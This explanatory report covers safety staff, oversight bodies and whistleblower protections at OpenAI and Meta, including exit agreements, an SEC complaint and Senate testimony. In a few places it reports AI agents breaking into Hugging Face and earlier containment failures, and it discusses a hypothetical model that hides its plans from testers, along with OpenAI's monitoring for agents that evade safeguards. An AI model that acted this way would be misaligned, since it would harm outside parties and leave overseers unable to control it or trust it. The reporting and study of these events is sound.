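# Safety staff, executives and government investigators at frontier AI companies

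## Who does safety work at a frontier AI company, and who asks about it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their own models. Since 2024, a series of disputes have concerned what happens when these employees learn something that regulators, members of Congress or journalists would also like to know. Safety staff tend to see a danger first, but they are bound by confidentiality. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained about this in an open letter. NBC Los Angeles reported that October that, according to the letter, AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the risks of their technology, with "only weak obligations" to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

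### The work and its findings

In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, its written policy on catastrophic risk, OpenAI made one team responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting such risks, and had that team report regularly to a group of senior staff. In their October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe the jobs they held at OpenAI until it dismissed them about a week earlier. Korbak studied monitorability, which is how far people can tell what a model is doing or planning, for instance by reading its written reasoning. He investigated why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's newest models. Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does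 what its developers intend. Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The most formal findings these people produce are test results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research against two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets, and "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

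Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (the fragments of text a model produces one at a time) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity.

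A finding may also be just an email from an engineer telling a manager that a test was too short or that a fix failed. Such an email is weak evidence about the model, but it can later show who knew of a problem and when.

Safety findings can delay a model's development or release. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical, whether or not anyone plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed its scaling because of that evidence and the July breach, and paused some training for two weeks.

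Companies also face pressure to do less safety work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* relays a Financial Times report of April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

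### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies that, in their words, hold "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. It reviews one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards are sufficient, then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. Executives make the decision and may reject the recommendation. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and that its leadership rotated on one-year terms. The framework OpenAI published that month did not name the members.

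OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has gained power since it was created in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations to the board, and chief executive Sam Altman was a member, as Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024) reported. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) that builds the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to the change, according to Fortune (2025).

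The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, reads the agreements as letting the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. That makes the committee the only one of the three bodies known to have the power to stop a release. Kolter has testified that the committee twice "formally requested a delay", and that its questions had the same effect on many other occasions. He also said it had met no pushback.

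It is harder to judge how independently the committee can use this power. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority, or said whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before July 2026. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

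The researchers' letter also mentions a Mission Advisory Council but doesn't say who its members are or what powers it has. Its name suggests that it advises, and nothing in the letter indicates that it has power over releases.

Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its written procedure, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025, so the text did not reflect the restructuring or the committee's power to require safety measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

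### The teams that OpenAI dissolved

The safety teams below these bodies have changed often. In 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do, and he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended its record of raising awareness of the risks.

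In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, its head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning, but said he would still do core safety work. In October it disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned at the same time. Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the Preparedness post in spring 2025. OpenAI then divided the work among several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governing it. Early in 2026 OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

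OpenAI reassigned most of the remaining staff, so the disbanding of a team does not prove that less safety work got done, but it does make responsibility harder to trace. Anyone with an awkward finding needs to know what the company has promised and who is working on it. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never tell.

### Six disclosure routes

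A disclosure route is a way for a safety finding to reach someone who can act on it. There are six, starting with the employee's own team and moving outward.

1. A manager. This is the quickest route, because the people who run a model can pause it the same day. The finding may also go no further, particularly if the manager answers for the launch date as well.

2. The board. Directors can overrule executives, and at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But directors depend heavily on executives for their information, and an employee who writes over a superior's head may pay for it later.

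3. An outside evaluator, meaning an independent organisation, such as METR or Redwood Research, that a developer lets examine its models or records. Evaluators can check a finding for themselves and sometimes publish what they learn. The risk lies in where cooperation ends and leaking begins. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and he says the company told him that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI replied, in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed, that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

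4. A regulator, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state attorney general. Regulators can demand documents and seek penalties, and whistleblower statutes usually cover reports to them. They can act only on the laws they enforce, and an investigation may take years.

5. A legislature. Its members can question executives in public and change the law. They cannot order a company to withdraw a model without passing a law first, and how well the law shields the employee varies from statute to statute.

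6. The press. Publication reaches everyone at once, and nobody can take it back. Statutes seldom protect it, and the company may sue for breach of contract or over trade secrets. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong people: Korbak and colleagues used part of their letter to deny that they had leaked a story about less monitorable model designs to The Information, a technology news outlet.

A report to a regulator usually has more legal protection than a conversation with an evaluator, even though the company invited the evaluator. Legal protection therefore does not decrease steadily along this list.

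### Requests and subpoenas

Investigators can also send the company an information request, which is a letter of questions with no legal compulsion. The company may answer all, some or none of them, and the sender can do little about a refusal except publicise it. In July 2024 Democratic senators wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI was meeting its public commitments on safety. When news of the three dismissals broke in October 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced "a demand for transparency", as Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. This was a request, because a caucus has no power to compel anyone. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), cites a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress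 who had asked about incidents other than the July breach.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The House and Senate delegate this power to their committees, whose rules let the chair issue a subpoena or require a vote. A person who defies a committee's subpoena may be cited for contempt, which can lead to prosecution or a civil suit. The majority party holds the chair and most of the seats on nearly every committee, so minority members usually cannot issue a subpoena without support from some majority members. Democrats have been the minority in both chambers since January 2025. Federal agencies do not need these votes to demand information. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can issue a civil investigative demand, which a court can enforce.

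The difference between a letter and a subpoena matters to employees as much as to companies. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement takes a risk by answering a letter, but is legally required to answer a subpoena, and the agreement is generally no defence for refusing.

### What the law protects

Most employment in the United States is at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation, which is punishing a worker, by dismissal or otherwise, for a protected disclosure. Whether a report is a protected disclosure depends on its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one.

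In a hypothetical case, a tester tells a state agency that her company has sent it falsified safety results, and a month later the company dismisses her, citing a missed training course. Her report is a protected disclosure because filing false results is illegal, the agency enforces that law, and she had seen the original numbers. It remains protected even if the numbers turn out to have an innocent explanation. If the company dismissed her because of the report, it retaliated. A court may well conclude that the missed course was a pretext if forty colleagues also missed it and kept their jobs.

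Now suppose that the results are genuine, that no law obliges the company to share them, and that they show its new model hiding its plans from testers. The danger is greater, but her legal position is worse because she has no lawbreaking to report. Ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly because training a model that people cannot monitor is not in itself a crime, and many of the restraints on developers are promises. The White House accord that OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026 commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", as Koch notes, but a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

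When a company breaks its own safety rules, it may be breaking the law or only its own policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower document than its Preparedness Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can be penalised under California law for breaking it. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the new document omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches Critical. If so, an employee who reported a breach of that commitment would be reporting a breach of company policy, not necessarily of the law. A lawyer might still find an offence, for example if the company had misled investors about its safeguards, but the employee would then be arguing about securities law even though their concern was the model.

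Statutes could protect reports simply because they warn of danger, and some newer ones move in that direction. But specialists disagree about which models are dangerous, so a law that protected every sincere warning would also protect some disclosures of trade secrets, or of security weaknesses an attacker could use, made because one employee misjudged the danger.

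## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, even with facts that were already public. Such clauses are common in exit agreements, but employers usually offer severance pay in return. OpenAI instead threatened to take away equity that people had already earned.

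### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which gave the holder a capped share of the company's profits. Many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries. The units vested over time, after which they supposedly belonged to the employee permanently. But OpenAI was a private company, so holders could sell only at tender offers, sales the company organised from time to time.

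The pressure to sign built up in stages:

1. On joining, an employee signed paperwork with a line about leaving. It required a "general release" within 60 days of departure, or OpenAI would cancel the vested units. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so few people gave the line much thought.

2. On leaving, the employee received the release, which turned out to be a long contract with confidentiality, arbitration and non-disparagement terms. In at least two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign it. When one of them asked for another week, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days".

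3. The non-disparagement clause covered statements to any third party. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the wording: the employee agreed to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

4. A secrecy clause obliged the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". In the first Vox story on the agreements, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach.

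5. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested units. A signatory who broke the terms was also liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

One former employee refused to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents in which it no longer threatened to cancel his equity units but warned that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept units he could not sell, and OpenAI could still have truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

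People disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. The LessWrong post at first described it as a ban on any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this was too broad, and that the part about "interference" only stopped people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships. A former employee who had moved to METR commented that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The commenter had always assumed that it allowed reasonable, factual criticism. But even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet, because few want to test a contract in court when they could lose most of their savings.

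The secrecy clause also misled the authorities, because an official who asked a former employee about OpenAI and heard nothing critical could not tell whether that person was satisfied or bound by contract. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, some of whom had gone on to work for the US and UK government institutes that test AI models. Several people on the list replied that they had never signed.

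### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reported that about $2 million of his equity was at stake. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

If Kokotajlo signed, he would keep the units, but he could not safely criticise OpenAI's published safety policy if a Senate aide asked him about it, or explain why he was holding back. If he refused, he could answer the aide, but OpenAI could cancel the units. He refused, to keep what he called his "freedom to speak up".

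His refusal put $2 million at risk and left him free to criticize OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could say that the company was behaving recklessly and use public documents to support that claim, but he could not publish an internal test result.

OpenAI eventually promised not to take the money, which Kokotajlo could not have counted on when he refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company "backed down in the face of media coverage" and that the law offered little protection.

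### What OpenAI changed in May 2024

Vox published its first story on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

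Four days after the apology, Vox published leaked company documents. Altman had signed the staff equity holding company's April 2023 incorporation papers, which gave OpenAI wide powers to take units back. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the threat explicitly, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They prove that he signed papers that gave OpenAI this power, but executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

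On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from the promise, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that it was unclear whether people who had refused to sign would get their equity back. The wording of the message suggests that they would, since it explicitly covered them.

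Commenters on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compared their release emails, which differed in wording. Some emails said that OpenAI was "releasing" the recipient from the non-disparagement clause. Others said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. The former employee at METR pointed out that changing the contract required a written document signed by both parties, so the legal effect of an informal email was uncertain. Another commenter wanted to announce their release but realised that the secrecy clause might still apply, so they asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission, which it gave. Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when the post went up, but OpenAI had probably released more, since others may have kept quiet because of the secrecy clause.

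### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, the dispute turned to what OpenAI's staff could tell the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law, and their lawyers then wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, whistleblowers also gave a copy to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. The Washington Post broke the story on 13 July. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release issued that day by the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, called OpenAI's contracts "restrictive and illegal".

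The lawyers objected to four terms in the agreements that staff had signed to get jobs, severance or other payments:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees gave up their right to the awards that the government pays to whistleblowers.

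The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The rule prohibits hindering anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report violates it. The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones.

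The consent requirement is the easiest of the four terms to judge under this rule. Suppose an employee believes that OpenAI has told investors about safeguards that do not exist. She has a right to report this to the SEC anonymously, but if she must first ask OpenAI for permission, she has to identify herself to the company.

The waiver of awards discourages reporting less directly. Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Someone who has waived the award takes the same career risk by reporting, with no prospect of compensation. The lawyers cited earlier SEC orders against companies that had used such waivers.

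They also cited precedents to argue that OpenAI could not settle the matter by rewriting its contracts. In 2015 the SEC penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, in its first case under the rule, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and tell former staff about their rights. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements with clients. The lawyers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that they also asked it to fine the company for each improper agreement. They wanted the agency to check whether anyone had broken a criminal law against punishing people who give law enforcement information about federal offences.

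The published excerpts of the exit agreement confirm the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses described in the complaint. The main public evidence for the consent requirement and the waiver of awards is the lawyers' description of documents they gave to the SEC. OpenAI's May announcement covered non-disparagement and equity but did not mention either of these terms.

Even a complete victory at the SEC would not have protected staff who warned of a dangerous model without alleging a securities violation.

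The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the agreements. It normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the complaint and closed the case without announcing it. The lawyers had cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which told agencies to use their existing powers to reduce AI's risks. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Gensler left the SEC the same month, but Rule 21F-17 remains in force.

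### Letters from Congress

Grassley asked OpenAI more specific questions than the other members of Congress who wrote to it that summer. His staff spoke to the company on 19 and 29 July and requested records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) sent Altman three questions, with answers due by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He asked how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that period.

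The question about permission would have shown how the alleged consent requirement worked in practice, but a low number of requests would have been hard to interpret because the employees with the most to report would have had the strongest reasons not to ask. Grassley was then the senior member of the Republican minority on the Senate Budget Committee, and his letter was an information request. No reply from OpenAI has become public.

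OpenAI did answer five other senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who had written in July. Schatz's office released their questions, which covered non-retaliation policies, whistleblower channels and whether outside experts could test models before release. In his reply of 31 July, Kwon pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI did not answer the senators' question about blocking people from tender offers, replying instead that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

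Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman about the clauses. They quoted the June 2024 open letter by AI company employees as announcing that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The open letter contains no such sentence, and its demands were addressed to all advanced AI companies.

### The Right to Warn letter

In the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that where governments do not oversee AI companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold those companies to account. Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory to use his own name while working for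 a frontier developer. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.

2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

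3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go public.

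In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders explains how much information each principle would release. Saunders is a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter and later testified to Congress. The first principle covers only opinions and public facts. The second allows confidential information to go to a small group of recipients. The third allows some of it to become public, but not trade secrets. The fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. OpenAI's changes in May 2024 had already met much of the first principle. Under the other three, a company would give up considerably more.

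### The case for confidentiality, and the reply

A frontier developer has good reasons to keep secrets. It spends huge sums on training methods that a rival could copy from a leaked report. Publishing a flaw in its safeguards before engineers have fixed it could help an attacker. Engineers may also stop writing blunt emails about failed tests if those emails could appear in a newspaper, and managers would then know less about the dangers.

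Outside evaluators also have to keep information confidential, because developers will not show their models to people who leak. The former employee at METR had kept to the exit agreement partly to be known as someone AI companies could trust with confidential information.

Saunders accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, but he objects to how broadly they define what is secret. He counts information as a trade secret only if it concerns how a system works and would help another organisation replicate it. "Confidential information" can mean anything that is not public. Under that definition, an employee could not tell outsiders that managers had openly told staff they did not care whether their system treated people fairly, even though this would reveal nothing about the technology.

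For sensitive material, he proposes an independent body with its own duty of secrecy. Without publishing the details, it could announce that it had received several concerns about a company and thought the company was acting irresponsibly. This would answer most of the security objection, provided the body had enough expertise to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

He also thinks openness is healthier for the company, because small problems that people can discuss do not grow into cover-ups. This only partly answers the worry about candour, because engineers might well speak more freely in public and still write less in internal emails.

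None of the arguments for secrecy justifies a non-disparagement clause. The confidentiality agreement already covers trade secrets, security flaws and private discussions, so the clause only adds a ban on using public information to criticise the company.

The fourth principle is much harder to defend, because someone has to decide when a process has failed. Saunders gives the example of an employee who reports a concern under a policy that promises a response within 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. Most people would probably sympathise with her. But if the company replies on day 29 that it has investigated and disagrees, she may think the process has failed even though the company thinks it has worked. The signatories did not say who should settle this, so if a company accepted the principle, each employee could end up deciding when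 its secrets become public.

### Exit terms in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since replaced the units that gave its old exit agreement so much force. According to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), the October 2025 restructuring converted them into standard equity, and in January 2026 the company moved to restricted stock units, a common form of share award. OpenAI may still be able to exclude former employees from share sales, depending on plan documents that companies seldom publish. The three researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 criticised it publicly about a week later, which is consistent with the company having dropped its non-disparagement clause.

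Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. After criticism on LessWrong in the summer of 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. Outsiders know little about the exit agreements that Google, Meta and xAI use for their AI staff.

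For most former employees, ordinary confidentiality agreements probably matter more than non-disparagement clauses. The former employee at METR ranked confidentiality agreements first among the pressures against criticising AI companies, since they cover anything a person saw at work. Next came informal punishments, such as a company collaborating less with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be seen as neutral experts.

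OpenAI and Anthropic gave up their non-disparagement terms voluntarily, but a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than a law that makes the clause void. In May 2025, Grassley, who never received a public answer to his letter, introduced a federal bill that would ban contracts in which AI workers waive their whistleblower rights.

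## Meta's research staff before the Senate

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had blocked, edited and erased research on the safety of children. Their claims concern virtual reality and social media, and neither witness worked on Meta's AI models. The case is still relevant to AI developers because Meta also develops AI, with the same legal department and the same kind of research staff. One of the two, Jason Sattizahn, stated in a declaration reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Hidden Harms* (2026) that employees constantly work across Meta's products, including Meta AI.

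Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. They included the company's research on Instagram. According to one slide, the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021.

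### What the researchers alleged

Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage from 2019 to 2023. In 2022 both joined Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets. Sattizahn studied harm to users in general, and Savage studied children's safety. They were among six current and former researchers who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Their testimony is in *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing.

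Both said that Meta tightened its control of research after Haugen's disclosures. It assigned lawyers to researchers who worked on sensitive subjects, and the lawyers reviewed plans, data and reports.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes research in which 44% of VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Such harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says a Meta lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotional or psychological harm from a study before it began. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he says that when he objected, she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

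He testified that lawyers also told researchers to have outside contractors collect the data, so that Meta could have it erased if it proved "too sensitive". After he wrote a report, lawyers told him which slides and lines to remove. Researchers had to delete their raw data within 90 days to protect the people they studied, so if a lawyer cut a finding from a report, there might soon be no other record of it.

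Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, lists similar interventions. Her lawyer never allowed her to do research with children under 13, although Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. To learn what was happening to children in VR, she read public app reviews instead. She also proposed Project Horton, a study of how to determine users' real ages. The chief technology officer approved it with more than $1 million in funding, but Meta cancelled it "with no explanation".

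The most serious allegation of deletion concerns an interview with a family in Germany. According to The Washington Post's account, summarised by PBS (2025), a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother in VR. Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered him to delete the recording, and that the final report left out the specific allegations. At the hearing he added that the brother was about eight or nine, and that the mother had wanted her older son to keep talking when Meta tried to stop the questions.

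Senator Chuck Grassley raised the possibility of retaliation. He said that Sattizahn received a good performance review in March 2023, warned managers in October 2023 about breaches of children's privacy law, and was dismissed six months later. The hearing record does not include Meta's reason for the dismissal.

The witnesses' sworn accounts of what lawyers told them in person are good evidence that those conversations took place, but weaker evidence of what executives intended. Savage inferred that only chief executive Mark Zuckerberg could have cancelled a project that the chief technology officer had approved. She also said most of the people she met in VR were under 13, judging by their voices. No one from Meta testified, and every senator who asked questions sided with the witnesses, so nobody cross-examined them.

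### Meta's reply

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that the claims were "nonsense" and that the documents had been "picked specifically to craft a false narrative". The company said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies since the start of 2022 on issues including youth safety and well-being.

Meta gave The Washington Post a longer answer, which Savage quotes and disputes line by line. The company said that its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. It said it had changed its procedures after Haugen's disclosures to make research accurate and high-quality. It also said it had dropped Project Horton because it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental controls were already public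 when Meta approved the project.

The researchers also point out that they never alleged a blanket ban. Project Horton shows that an approved study may never take place, and Sattizahn says that the six whistleblowers carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. Comparing drafts with final reports could show whether lawyers changed the findings, which the number of studies cannot. A week after the hearing, a bipartisan group of senators demanded all of Meta's internal research on the risks to users under 13 and its procedures for reviewing research, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

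Meta neither confirmed nor denied the German deletion, but said that privacy law requires a company to delete information from children under 13 unless it has verifiable parental consent. The researchers say they never interviewed the younger boy, recorded nothing that identified him, and had his mother's consent. The researchers probably read European law too narrowly, which covers information about any identifiable person, and Meta knew which family it had visited. But the mother's consent weakens Meta's defence, and the company could have kept an anonymous note of what the family reported.

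### What attorney-client privilege covers

Senator Ashley Moody asked the witnesses about a report that Meta had suggested two ways to make sensitive research less risky. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications from "adverse parties", or they could write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Both witnesses confirmed the report.

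Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. It exists so that clients will be honest with their lawyers, who can then talk them out of breaking the law. At Meta the client is the company, so a researcher cannot waive the privilege on her own, and she takes an extra legal risk if she gives a privileged memo to an outsider.

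The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Suppose a researcher finds that a fifth of the children in her study met an abusive stranger, and she emails a company lawyer to ask whether Meta must report it. Her question and the lawyer's answer are privileged, but her results are not, and an investigator can ask her about them under oath. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email about the product does not make the email privileged. But if the lawyer advises her to leave the question about strangers out of her next survey, that advice is privileged, and if she follows it, there will be no new results for an investigator to demand.

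Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses the privilege by using a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Some courts extend this to other serious misconduct, such as destroying evidence.

### Three courts and the same four documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents are about teenagers' mental health and exposure to harmful content, not VR, but they date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Sattizahn and Savage both worked at Meta.

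Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four documents privately and described them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms because of lawsuits. The last covered legal advice about a presentation to executives.

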